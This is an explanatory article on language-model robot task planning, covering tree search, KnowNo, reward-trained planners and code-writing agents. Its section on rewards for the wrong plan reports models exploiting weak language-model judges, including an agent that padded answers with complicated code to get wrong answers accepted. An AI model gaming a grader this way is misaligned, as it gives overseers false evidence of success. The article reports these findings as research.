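In a home, the planner often has incomplete information about the state of the house. *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning* (Lee, Hsu and Zhao, 2023) introduces LLM-MCTS for this situation. The program queries a language model several times about where an object might be. If six of ten answers put the mug in the sink, three on the table and one in a cupboard, the program assigns those places probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Each round of the search then draws one possible arrangement of the house and simulates actions in it.

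The program also asks the model several times for a next step and explores the more frequent suggestions first. As the search gathers evidence about an action, the program gives the suggestions less weight, so a poor first suggestion doesn't have to determine the plan.

Lee and colleagues report that using the model both to choose actions and to predict the world worked better than using it for either alone. Wizwand's *Embodied Task Planning on VirtualHome Novel Apartment (Unseen)*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists success rates for GPT-3.5 in unfamiliar apartments. On simple tasks, LLM-MCTS succeeded 82.9% of the time, compared with 74.3% when the model chose actions directly. On the hardest new tasks, the rates were 38.8% and 6.9%.

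Lee and colleagues suggest that a model should predict the world when that takes less knowledge than choosing actions. In their example of air travel, a model that chooses the next flight directly needs an answer for every pair of starting point and destination. If it predicts the world instead, it needs only the list of direct flights, which a search program can use to find the route.

Zhang and colleagues let a language model guide the search in a different way. In their practical method, SLINVIT, the model writes a short program that calculates what share of the conditions for a task the current state meets. A person checks the program once for each type of task. SLINVIT then tries short sequences of the model's suggested actions and chooses the one with the highest total:

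```
value of the state reached + λ × sum of the model's probabilities for the actions
```

The weight λ controls how much the language model's preferences count. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, SLINVIT looked two steps ahead. With three suggestions at each step, it would compare nine sequences. It completed 97% of the 134 tasks, while Reflexion, a method that has the model write comments on its failed attempts, completed 92.5%, a difference of six tasks. Both used GPT-3.

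SLINVIT tests its options by running copies of the simulated household, for example opening the fridge in one and picking up the mug in another. A real robot can't copy its surroundings, so it would need an accurate simulator or a language model that predicts the outcomes, as in RAP.

### KnowNo: asking a person when several options remain

Sometimes the robot lacks information that only the user has. If there are two mugs on the table, looking further ahead won't reveal which one the user means by "wash the mug". *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask.

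The KnowNo paper points out that the probability of a whole sentence is a poor score because it depends heavily on the sentence's length. In KnowNo, the language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question, and its probabilities for the five letters are the scores, so an option's length no longer affects its score directly.

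These scores may still be too confident or not confident enough. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one. For a target of 85%, the basic procedure is:

1. Collect 400 example situations and label the right option in each.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to each right option.
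3. Find the highest threshold that at least 341 of those 400 probabilities reach. The number is 401 × 0.85, rounded up.
4. In a new situation, keep every option whose probability reaches the threshold.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the examples, its right option is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 401 right options, so the chance that it is among the top 341 is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong.

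Suppose the threshold is 0.25. If the blue mug scores 0.48, the white mug 0.31 and every other option less than 0.25, two options remain and the robot asks which mug to wash. If only the blue mug reaches the threshold, the robot washes it without asking.

An unlucky set of examples could produce a threshold that is too high. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter setting, which gives a 99% chance that the target rate holds for the set they collected. For tasks with several steps, they record the lowest probability given to a right option at any step. The target rate then applies to the whole task, so it already accounts for errors that add up across steps.

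They tested KnowNo on two real robots. One picked up and put away or threw out objects in an office kitchen, and the other sorted toy food according to a person's preferences:

| Measure | Office kitchen | Sorting food |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 85% | 75% |
| Correct plans | 87% | 76% |
| Completed tasks | 76% | 74% |
| Trials with a question | 67% | 92% |
| Correct plans without any help | 62% | 41% |

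The plans met the target in both settings, but the task completion rate in the kitchen was well below it. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen step, that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, and that the person answers correctly. It also holds only on average over situations like the examples, so it doesn't ensure 85% success in a different home or for one particularly confusing request.

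The guarantee also does not limit how many questions the robot asks. A robot that always asked would meet any target, as long as the person always answered correctly. In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, whose answers favoured some letters over others. A simpler method, which added options until their combined probability was high enough, asked for help in 81% of the kitchen trials and produced the same share of correct plans.

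### Scoring steps since 2025

Research on tree search has continued. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey from August 2026, still covers RAP, and *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) follows LLM-MCTS in VirtualHome, using GPT-4o both to predict the world and to suggest actions. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) aims to make such searches more efficient. It tests RAP with Claude models, but on only ten Blocksworld problems because of the cost.

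The Claude test also shows a practical obstacle to SayCan's method, which requires the model's probability for each skill's description. The standard interface didn't give access to these probabilities, so the researchers used scores from a separate evaluator.

Models that write the next step or call a tool have largely replaced those that score a complete list of skills. Gemini Robotics ER 2, one of the newer models, can detect visually that a fridge is shut, for example, which removes one reason to train a separate value function for every skill. Reasoning models can also compare alternatives in text before they answer, which partly replaces a search tree.

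However, a written step doesn't come with a probability of success. A robot about to put a bowl in the microwave still needs a way to decide whether it is sure enough to act or should first ask if the bowl is metal.

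## Training a language model to plan by reward

SayCan and KnowNo use scores to choose among steps, but they leave the language model unchanged. If it suggests picking up the salmon before opening the fridge, it will keep making that mistake. Engineers can also use reward to change the model. They score the results of the plans it writes and adjust its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make plans like the successful ones more likely.

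*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes work in which reinforcement learning changes a language model from work in which the two are only used together, as in SayCan. It has another category for language models that help to train a separate controller, for example by writing its reward function.

### GLAM: learning in a text world

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) introduced GLAM, an early method for training a language model through its own actions, in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it in a simulated room described in words. The model, Flan-T5, had six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", for tasks such as putting one object next to another. At each step, a program computed the model's probability for each command's words, as SayCan does, and picked a command at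 random according to those probabilities.

The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also needs a value function, so a small network attached to Flan-T5 predicted future reward. Training made a command more probable in similar situations if it led to more reward than predicted, and less probable if it led to less.

Flan-T5 completed 80% of its tasks after 250,000 steps of practice. A version without most of its language training was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, so language training made learning much faster. Practice also worked better than imitation. On the simplest task, going to an object, the reward-trained model succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 73% for a copy trained on the same number of steps from a perfect demonstrator.

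But the new ability was narrow. Unfamiliar object names did not lower the model's success rate, but it fell to 12% when Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". In French, the model reached the object 2% of the time, compared with 30% when commands were chosen at random.

### Comparing plans within a group

Many recent planners learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboGPT-R1*, explain that it needs no extra network to predict the reward, because it compares several answers to the same question:

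1. The model writes several plans for one task, sampled at random so that they differ.
2. A program gives each plan a reward.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the plan is above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more probable and plans with a negative advantage less probable.
5. A limit on each update and a penalty for moving far from the starting model keep the changes small.

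```
advantage = (reward of the plan − mean reward of the group)
            / standard deviation of the rewards in the group
```

Suppose the model writes eight plans for the kitchen. Two succeed and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The numbers change as the model improves:

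| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

Every step in a plan gets the same advantage. If a plan fails only because it omits start(microwave), training also makes its correct first step, open(fridge), less probable. The method relies on open(fridge) also appearing in successful plans, so that the effects balance out over many groups.

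When all eight plans fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. (The formula would divide zero by zero, so programs add a tiny number to the denominator or skip the group.) Such groups are common on hard tasks. If each plan has a 25% chance of success, about 10% of groups contain only failures, but if the chance is 1%, about 92% do.

A model needs some ability at a task before GRPO can improve it. *VIKI-R* (2025), which covers planning for teams of robots, reports clear gains only on tasks where the starting model already gave some correct answers. Researchers usually first train the model to imitate example plans, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then train it with rewards.

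### Partial credit

Another response is to give failed plans different rewards. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, built a planner called SymPlan, whose training relies on a program that tracks the effect of each step. Apart from terms for the format and length of the answer, the reward is:

```
reward = −0.5 + 2.5 × (share of goal conditions met)
         − 1    if any step violated a precondition
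         + 0.5  if every goal condition is met
```

In the kitchen, a perfect plan would get a reward of 2.5. A plan that reaches the goal but also tries to open an already open fridge would get 1.5. Leaving out start(microwave) would give 1.375, because three of the four conditions hold, and doing nothing would give −0.5.

If all eight plans fail, but one meets three conditions and the others meet two, the best plan has an advantage of +2.65 and the rest have −0.38, so the model can learn from the group. But +2.65 is larger than the advantage of either successful plan in the earlier example, even though this plan leaves the salmon cold. Subtracting the mean removes information about how good the group was overall, and dividing by the standard deviation hides how small the differences within it were.

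In *SLoSa*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) grade failed plans by type. An unreadable plan receives −1, a plan with an impossible step between −0.9 and −0.7, a plan that breaks a safety rule between −0.6 and −0.4, and a safe plan that misses the goal between −0.3 and −0.1. A successful plan receives 1. Within each range, the reward depends on how many steps a search program would still need to reach the goal.

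### TGPO: rewarding subgoals that a solver can reach

*TGPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to divide household tasks into subgoals and uses a solver to find the individual actions. The model receives an instruction and a scene graph, a text description of the rooms, furniture and objects in a house, with their locations and states. It lists the parts of the task in words, then writes a subgoal for each in PDDL. For the salmon, the subgoals might be `hot(salmon)` and `on(salmon, plate)`.

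The name stands for trace-guided policy optimization, and the "trace" is the list in words. Training adds a correction to GRPO:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same instruction.
2. The solver tries to reach each subgoal in turn, starting from the state that the previous one left. If it cannot reach one of them, the answer earns 0.
3. If it reaches them all, a much larger language model judges how fully the resulting plan carries out the instruction. The reward is that score, from 0 to 1.
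4. For some low-scoring answers, another large model corrects the list of parts, for example by adding a forgotten mug or changing the order.
5. The model being trained writes new subgoals for the corrected list. These answers get their own rewards and join the group before the program calculates the advantages.

The solver's check alone would not be enough, because a model asked to heat the salmon and wash the mug could write only `clean(mug)`, a goal the solver can easily achieve.

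The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, and fine-tuned it on example answers before training it with rewards. The scenes in their dataset averaged 142 items, counting rooms, furniture and objects. They tested the model on new tasks from the same generator, on 50 requests written by people, and on two public collections, PARTNR and BEHAVIOR-1K, whose scenes averaged 65 and 11.5 items respectively. "Complex" instructions name the objects and actions, while "abstract" ones are requests such as "Prepare the home for guests tonight."

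| Planner | Complex | Abstract | Written by people | PARTNR | BEHAVIOR-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, writing actions | 25% | 9% | 22% | 69% | 35% |
| SayPlan, a prompted planner that revises its plans | 34% | 22% | 27% | 72% | 44% |
| Qwen after example answers only | 71% | 38% | 56% | 72% | 64% |
| The same model after GRPO | 76% | 51% | 66% | 76% | 67% |
| TGPO | 77% | 70% | 74% | 83% | 70% |
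| TGPO, writing actions directly | 55% | 44% | 54% | 62% | 54% |

The low scores for GPT-5 are weak evidence about what large models can do, because the researchers kept planning time short by running it without extra reasoning. Comparing the Qwen versions is more useful. Before any training, Qwen scored 0% on the first three sets, so example answers account for most of the improvement on complex tasks. Reward mattered more for abstract tasks, where GRPO added 13 percentage points and the corrections added another 19.

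Some of those 19 points may come from copying a better model. A model with 235 billion parameters wrote the corrected lists, and training makes those lists more probable when they earn a high reward. The GRPO version was trained without them. Language models also graded task completion in the first three columns and gave partial scores, so these are not strict success rates. On PARTNR and BEHAVIOR-1K, which have explicit goals that a program can check, TGPO led GRPO by six and three points, respectively.

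Without the solver, the model had to write every action itself, and its score on abstract tasks fell from 70% to 44%. It often failed because a step violated a constraint.

In a physics simulator, Liu, Li and colleagues combined the planner with a vision-language-action model and gave the system ten tasks that recombined familiar skills. Although 90% of the plans passed the solver's check, task completion was only 36%, compared with 23% for the vision-language-action model alone. The planner seems to have helped, though ten tasks is a small sample. Most of the remaining failures came from the robot's movements.

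### Gains on tasks left out of training

Three other planners show how much reward adds after imitation. RoboGPT-R1 works from images as well as text, while SymPlan and SLoSa receive a description of the scene:

| Planner and test | Before training | After imitation | After reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGPT-R1, household tasks like those in training | 1% | 42% | 55% |
| RoboGPT-R1, a different simulator | 15% | not reported | 22% |
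| SymPlan, 97 held-out household tasks | 77% | 92% | 96% |
| SLoSa with a 4-billion-parameter model, new problems in four familiar domains | 0% | 59% | 71% |

Training by reward helped RoboGPT-R1 most on long tasks, where its success rate rose from 26% to 50%. The different simulator is a harder test. GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model without such training, reached 57% there. Most of what RoboGPT-R1 learned seems specific to the tasks and actions it practised.

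SymPlan's final version, which also rewards short answers, scored 97% and cut the average answer from 999 tokens to 207. The best large model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 94%. But Shi and colleagues also used the 97 test tasks to monitor training, and about half of those tasks are altered versions of others. SymPlan's three-point lead could partly reflect choices that suited this particular test.

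After imitation alone, the model solved 91% of the tasks with a single attempt and 99% when it had ten. It could already write a valid plan for nearly every task, which suggests that reward training mainly made it do so more reliably.

SLoSa's advantage is its small size. The smallest version needs under 4 GB of memory and runs on a computer that a robot can carry, although it takes about 18 seconds to produce a plan. Xu and colleagues report scores of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the same problems. But they had every model answer without written reasoning, so these scores are weak evidence of how those models would normally perform.

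In 30 trials with a real robot arm that stacked blocks, a checker accepted 19 plans from the reward-trained SLoSa model and 17 from the version trained only by imitation. The arm completed 14 of the reward-trained model's accepted plans and 13 of the other's. A difference of one completed task could easily be due to chance.

### Rewards for the wrong plan

Training makes a model more likely to produce whatever earns reward, even if the engineers didn't want it. RoboGPT-R1's reward depends mostly on how well a plan matches a reference plan. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that simple matching encourages long plans, since extra steps are likely to match something. They measure the match as the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the reference plan. Success reached 55% with this measure, compared with 44%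 when each step had to match the reference step in the same position.

The better measure still has faults. With the twelve-step kitchen plan as the reference, a plan that omits start(microwave) matches 11 of the 12 steps and scores 0.92. A plan that washes the mug and wipes the table first, then heats and serves the salmon, is valid but scores only 0.83, because only ten steps remain in the reference order. The formula divides by the length of the reference, so extra steps don't lower the score, and a plan that repeated every possible action often enough would get a perfect score.

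A program that checks the goal avoids these errors, but it cannot easily check a request such as "prepare the home for guests", so TGPO uses a language model as a judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, with written answers to medical and science questions, that a model can learn to exploit a weak judge. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak judge, supplied the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while those from a panel of stronger judges rose much less. With a better judge, the two sets of scores stayed close. *Gaia2* (2026) describes a software agent that learned to fill its answers with complicated code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers.

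TGPO's final tests used different judges from its training, so this kind of error is less likely to explain its results. Weaknesses that the judges share could still explain them.

### Simulators and unfamiliar skills

Reward training needs thousands of attempts, which would take too long in a real kitchen and probably break objects. Shi and colleagues consider even a full physics simulation too slow for training a planner. Their checker takes milliseconds because it only updates a list of facts. In the checker, grasp(mug) always works if its preconditions hold, so the model gets no practice with wet mugs or sticking doors.

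The planner also learns with a particular set of skills, such as the 24 prewritten actions in TGPO. Liu, Li and colleagues leave adapting that set to new tasks and environments for future work. Combining familiar skills can also be difficult. *StructRL* (2026) rewarded vision-language-action models for completing intermediate steps, which helped on the tasks they practised, but success stayed low for every model tested on 16 long tasks left out of that training.

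### Letting the model write the reward

A language model can also help a robot learn a skill it lacks, such as opening the fridge, by writing a reward function for the movement. A separate controller then tries to maximise that reward. For open(fridge), the language model might write code that calculates:

```
reward = 0.2 × closeness of the gripper to the handle
         + 0.8 × how far the door has opened
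```

The result is a skill rather than a plan. The language model's own weights don't change.

The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes two early systems of this kind. In Language to Rewards, a conventional controller used the reward function directly to compute movements. In Eureka, the language model read the simulator's source code and wrote several reward functions, and a program trained a controller on each. The model then used a summary of the training statistics to write improved versions. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

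A robot can also earn these rewards without completing the task. With the function above, it could collect a little reward forever by holding its gripper next to the handle. *RDA* (2026), a successor to Eureka, adds a visual review of the robot's behaviour, so the language model can identify which part of the task went wrong without inferring it from statistics.

Someone still has to define success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka's feedback depends on an existing measure of how well the controller performs the task. For a fridge door, that measure could be the door's final angle, but a measure of whether a mug is properly washed is harder to write.

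The search also takes a lot of computation. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a small version of Eureka, with two rounds of two reward functions each. Each of the four training runs started from scratch and used 4,096 simulated environments in parallel for 2,250 learning iterations. By default, Eureka uses 16 reward functions per round, according to *RF-Agent* (2026).

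Newer methods try to avoid some of the training. CARD, described in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), revises the reward function without training a new controller each time. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) drops reward training altogether and has the language model rewrite the controller's code after each attempt. This takes much less time and computation but performs worse on tasks that benefit from long training.

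## Planning as writing a program

A language model can also write a plan as code. The code calls functions that engineers supply. Some of them carry out skills, and others report what the cameras see. Unlike a model-written reward function, this code runs the robot itself. A program for the kitchen might look like this:

```
if closed(fridge):
    open(fridge)
open(microwave)
pick(salmon)
place(salmon, microwave)
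close(microwave)
start(microwave)
close(fridge)

for mug in mugs_on(table):
    wash(mug)
wipe(table)

while running(microwave):
    wait(5)
open(microwave)
pick(salmon)
place(salmon, plate)
```

The program opens the fridge only if it is shut. The `for` loop washes every mug on the table, whether there are none or five, and the `while` loop makes the robot wait until the microwave stops. A flat list of steps fixes all of this before the robot starts. The twelve-step plan contains exactly one `wash(mug)`, and the robot would open the microwave too early if washing and wiping took less than 4 minutes.

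A planner that replans after every step can react in the same ways, but it has to call the language model each time. A program chooses between its branches almost instantly, but it handles only the cases the model wrote code for. For example, if there is also a fork on the table, the loop leaves it there, and wipe(table) fails because the table isn't clear.

Code can also do arithmetic. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of moving a Coke can "a bit to the right". A program can read the gripper's position, add 10 centimetres and move there, whereas a planner that writes steps needs a skill for exactly that movement.

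### ProgPrompt: a prompt written as code

ProgPrompt, a 2022 system by Singh and colleagues, lays out its prompt as a Python program. The robot's skills appear as imported functions and the objects in the room as a list of names. Three complete functions serve as examples, including one for washing a mug. The prompt ends with the name of a new function, such as `microwave_salmon`, and the language model writes the code for that function.

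The model imitates two features of the examples. Comments say what the next few lines are for, and assertions check a condition before a step and give a way to restore it. In simplified form, one generated program continues like this after the robot has picked up the salmon:

```
# put salmon in microwave
assert salmon in hands,    else: find(salmon), grab(salmon)
assert close to microwave, else: find(microwave)
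assert microwave is open,  else: open(microwave)
putin(salmon, microwave)
```

At each assertion during execution, an interpreter takes the relevant facts from the simulator and asks a language model whether the condition is true. The recovery steps also have preconditions, so the one-armed kitchen robot couldn't carry out the last recovery step while holding the salmon.

Singh and colleagues tested the features on ten tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, with five runs of each:

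| Model and prompt | Success | Executability | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, comments and assertions | 34% | 84% | 65% |
| GPT-3, comments only | 28% | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-3, assertions only | 30% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-3, neither | 18% | 68% | 42% |
| GPT-3, examples in plain English | 0% | 36% | 42% |
| Codex, comments and assertions | 40% | 90% | 72% |

With 50 runs in each row, removing either feature led to two or three fewer successes, which could be chance. Removing both led to eight fewer. The format seems to have mattered more, since even the bare code prompt led to nine successes and the English prompt to none. However, a second model had to translate the English steps into the simulator's actions, and that translation may have caused some of the failures.

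Every run succeeded at putting salmon in the fridge, but none succeeded at microwaving it. This was partly because the scoring accepted only one final position for the cooked fish, when either a table or a counter would have been fine. But the programs met only 24% of the microwaving task's goal conditions on average, so many must have gone wrong in other ways too.

On a real robot arm, seven of nine trials with fruit, bottles and containers succeeded. Singh and colleagues left the assertions out of these trials because the robot couldn't track the state of the table reliably enough to check them. Later planners, including Vote-Tree-Planner, build on ProgPrompt.

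### Code as Policies: functions written on demand

In Code as Policies, the model may call a function that doesn't exist yet. A separate program finds any undefined functions in the code and prompts the model to write them. It then checks the new functions in the same way, until all the code is built from functions that the engineers supplied. Given a request to stack some blocks, the model might call `stack_objs_in_order`, then write that function as a loop that calls an existing skill for putting one object on another.

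Writing functions on demand helped the stronger models. On 37 robot-programming problems with automatic tests, the best version of Codex solved 95% when it could do this and 81% when it had to write everything in one piece, a difference of about five problems.

Liang and colleagues also tested the system on a simulated arm with coloured blocks and bowls. On multi-step instructions unlike those in the prompt, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 64% for a planner that wrote steps in plain language. CLIPort, a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations, scored 0%. On instructions that required geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, the program-writing system succeeded 62% of the time, and the plain-language planner couldn't attempt them. On familiar geometric tasks, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and the program-writing system 89%.

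Writing functions on demand makes it harder to tell a useful helper function from a call to an ability the robot doesn't have. If the model calls `peel(potato)`, the system will prompt the model to write that function, and it will probably write something, even though the robot has no peeling skill. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible and gives no way to know in advance whether the code is correct.

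### RoboEval: running one program in many situations

A program with branches may work when the fridge is shut and fail when it is open, so a single successful run is weak evidence that the program is correct. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) introduced RoboEval, a test that runs each program from several starting situations. Its simulator tracks only simple facts, such as who is in which room, and records the robot's actions.

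Rules then check that record, because a robot could give a correct final answer by luck. For example, a robot asked how many conference rooms have no markers could guess the right number without visiting any of them. Another task is to tell Alice to meet the user in the lobby if she would like lunch. Her answer varies between test situations, and the robot must pass on the message only when she says yes.

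The test has 16 tasks, each worded in five ways, giving 80 prompts. Five models each wrote 50 programs per prompt. GPT-4 wrote no correct program for one prompt, while StarCoder, a smaller model trained on code, wrote none for 39. Small changes in wording could matter. For example, replacing "ask" with "inquire" seemed to make some models less likely to call the robot's `ask` function.

The commonest failure came from the phrase "come back and tell me". To come back, the program has to store the robot's location before it leaves:

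```
start = get_current_location()
…
go_to(start)
```

Many programs left out the first line. Some then sent the robot to an invented place, such as a kitchen the request hadn't mentioned.

Hu and colleagues also used the simulator to screen programs before a robot ran them. They tested each program in five randomly generated situations and requested a new one if the code crashed or attempted an impossible action. All five models improved with more retries, but for some tasks, three of them could still fail to produce any program that ran. The screening also did not check whether a program met the task's requirements, so it would pass one that brought the robot back to the wrong room, as long as that room existed.

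### Programs that search for the plan

In these systems, the model works out the order of the steps and writes it into the code. A model can instead write a program that searches for the order. For the kitchen, such a program would contain the preconditions and effects of each skill, try different sequences and stop when all four goal conditions are met.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner*, distinguish three ways of using a language model: writing the plan directly, translating the request for an existing solver, and writing the solver. They argue that translation generalises poorly because each kind of task needs its own solver and interface. Their experiments compare direct planning with generated code but leave out translation, so they cannot show whether writing a solver is better than using an existing one.

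When Chen and colleagues only asked the model for code, it often wrote a program that printed a plan it had already made up, without searching for one. Their system therefore uses the same model in three roles, to write the code, to write a separate program that checks the answer, and to decide whether to accept the answer or ask for a better version. A simple rule-based script also looks for signs of real computation, such as loops and search. The system allows up to three rounds of revision and stops any program that runs for more than 50 seconds.

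The seven tasks included Blocksworld, lifting boxes with several robots, and finding paths for drones and model cars, with 140 problems in each. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Method | Average over seven tasks | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Plan written directly | 14% | 1% |
| Steps scored as in SayCan | 16% | 1% |
| Steps from HMAS-2, a planner for robot teams | 20% | 1% |
| Code written once | 31% | 0% |
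| OpenAI's Code Interpreter | 34% | 0% |
| Code-as-Symbolic-Planner | 52% | 48% |

Much of the new system's lead over Code Interpreter comes from Blocksworld. On the other six tasks, the new system averaged 53% and Code Interpreter 40%, though Code Interpreter was slightly ahead on two of them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the new system averaged 64%, compared with 29% for code written once. Reasoning models now solve most small Blocksworld problems without running code, so the gap between direct planning and generated search is probably smaller today.

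Removing either the checking program or the script lowered GPT-4o's average by about ten percentage points. Nearly half of each drop came from one task, arranging boxes into shapes.

The generated search code was often too slow for the largest problems and could run past the 50-second limit even when it was correct in principle. Chen and colleagues suggest combining generated code with existing planners, which are faster but less flexible.

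### Building a planner once

Code-as-Symbolic-Planner calls the language model again for every new problem. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, a position paper for the planning conference ICAPS, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should use language models to build planners and then run those planners without the model.

Part of their argument is that a model that plans each request from scratch reuses none of its work, even if the next request is almost the same. Putting the model inside a search, as RAP does, wastes more computation because the search calls the model repeatedly. To reduce the number of calls, designers limit how many possibilities the search explores, so it may miss a plan that exists. Code that lists the possible next states takes far less time to run than a model call, and developers can test it before using it.

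Katz and colleagues describe three things a model could write. The first is the parts of a search program: a function that lists possible next states, a test for the goal, and a heuristic, which estimates how far a state is from the goal. The second is a formal description for an existing solver. The third is a policy, a program that chooses actions directly for every problem of a certain kind. They consider policies the closest to realistic use, because such a program can gather information while it acts and repeat a step for an unknown number of objects.

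They also note that a person usually has to decide which facts make up a state, and that current methods tend to revise one version of the code at a time, so an early mistake can persist. A model may also write correct code for a bad strategy. One recent method reduces that risk by having the model write the strategy as pseudo-code and test it on examples before turning it into a program.

The argument for writing a program is strongest for tasks that recur. A robot that loads the same microwave every evening can reuse one good program for hundreds of meals, but writing a program for a request that is never repeated saves no later work.

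### Coding agents that solve a class of problems

Katz and colleagues mainly discuss planning with discrete states and actions. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on problems that also involve geometry and physics. It used coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading files, writing code and running it. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

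Each of the 28 simulated environments is a class of problems. In one, for example, a robot has to put cubes on a shelf, and the number of cubes and their starting positions vary. An agent had to write one program for the whole class:

1. The agent received a description of the task, the possible actions and the goal. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, where it had Python and two mathematical libraries but no ready-made robot skills.
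2. It could start new examples in the simulator, try actions and look at the results, including images. The simulator ran outside the sandbox, so the agent couldn't read its source code.
3. It wrote its own tests and revised the program until it was satisfied or had used $20 of model time.
4. The researchers froze the program and ran it on 100 new examples, with 60 seconds for each. No language model was available at this stage.

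Merler and colleagues repeated this five times for each agent and environment. For comparison, they ran engineered planners in the 16 environments that had them. They also tested two simpler methods with Opus 5, both with access to the simulator's source code. One wrote a single program, and the other, LLMGenPlan, revised its program in response to fixed error messages but could not run its own tests.

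| Method | 16 environments with a planner | All 28 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered planners | 47% | – |
| Opus 5, one program without revision | 10% | 7% |
| Opus 5, LLMGenPlan | 36% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 82% | 74% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 86% |

The gap between LLMGenPlan and Claude Code is the best evidence that running experiments helps. Both used Opus 5 and had the same budget, but only LLMGenPlan could read the source code. With access to the source code, Claude Code's average rose from 74% to 84%, and GPT-6 Astra's rose from 86% to 95%.

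The comparison with the engineered planners is less even. Those planners had hand-written skills and rules but started afresh on each example, while the agents had practised in the same environment. Practice is a real advantage for a robot that will meet many similar problems. Mendez-Mendez had found that planners calling a language model during a task did worse than engineered ones. Merler and colleagues used stronger models as well as a different method, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the benefit of writing the program in advance.

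The records show how the agents revised their programs. In the shelf task, the simulator reported the positions of objects but not of the robot's hand. One agent therefore had the arm hold a cube in different poses and used the cube's reported positions to correct its model of the arm. This reduced the average error from 38.9 mm to 1.8 mm.

In another environment, the robot could fetch a nearby block surrounded by obstacles or, in some examples, an unobstructed block on a distant table. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program that kept trying the nearby block and succeeded 15% of the time. Adding the distant block as a fallback raised this to 56%, and later changes raised it to 83%. The final program solved all 80 examples that had a distant block but only three of the 20 that didn't, so it succeeded mostly by avoiding the surrounded block.

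Writing a program cost up to $20, but the finished programs needed much less computation than the planners. In the 14 environments where they could be compared, the GPT-6 Astra programs took 0.5 seconds per example, the Opus 5 programs 2.1 seconds and the planners 29 seconds.

Program quality could vary widely between runs. On the shelf task, Opus 5's programs solved anywhere from none to all of the examples. Tasks that involved sweeping or pouring many small objects remained hard, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded 3% of the time on one and 14% on another.

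Some programs had the wrong goal. In a sorting task, the agents using GPT-6 Astra inferred that a cube's place in the list of objects determined its bin. The rule worked with four cubes but failed on every example with twenty. An agent that could read the source code found the correct bin for each cube, which raised the success rate from 43% to 95%.

All the programs received exact positions for every object. A real kitchen robot would have to estimate them, and the study doesn't test how well the programs would work when those estimates are wrong.

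### Coding agents with cameras and real arms

*Embodied First Exam* (2026) lists several other systems from 2026 in which the agent works from images. In one of them, Agent as Policy, a general-purpose agent interprets camera images, writes programs and sends motion commands to real robots.

*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such agents depend on the functions they receive. It tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. In the easiest version, the functions handled most of the seeing and grasping. In the hardest, the model had to combine basic operations, such as outlining an object in an image and calculating joint angles. Average success fell at each step from the easiest version to the hardest. Early results with code-writing models, including those from *Code as Policies*, therefore depended partly on how people had designed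 the functions.

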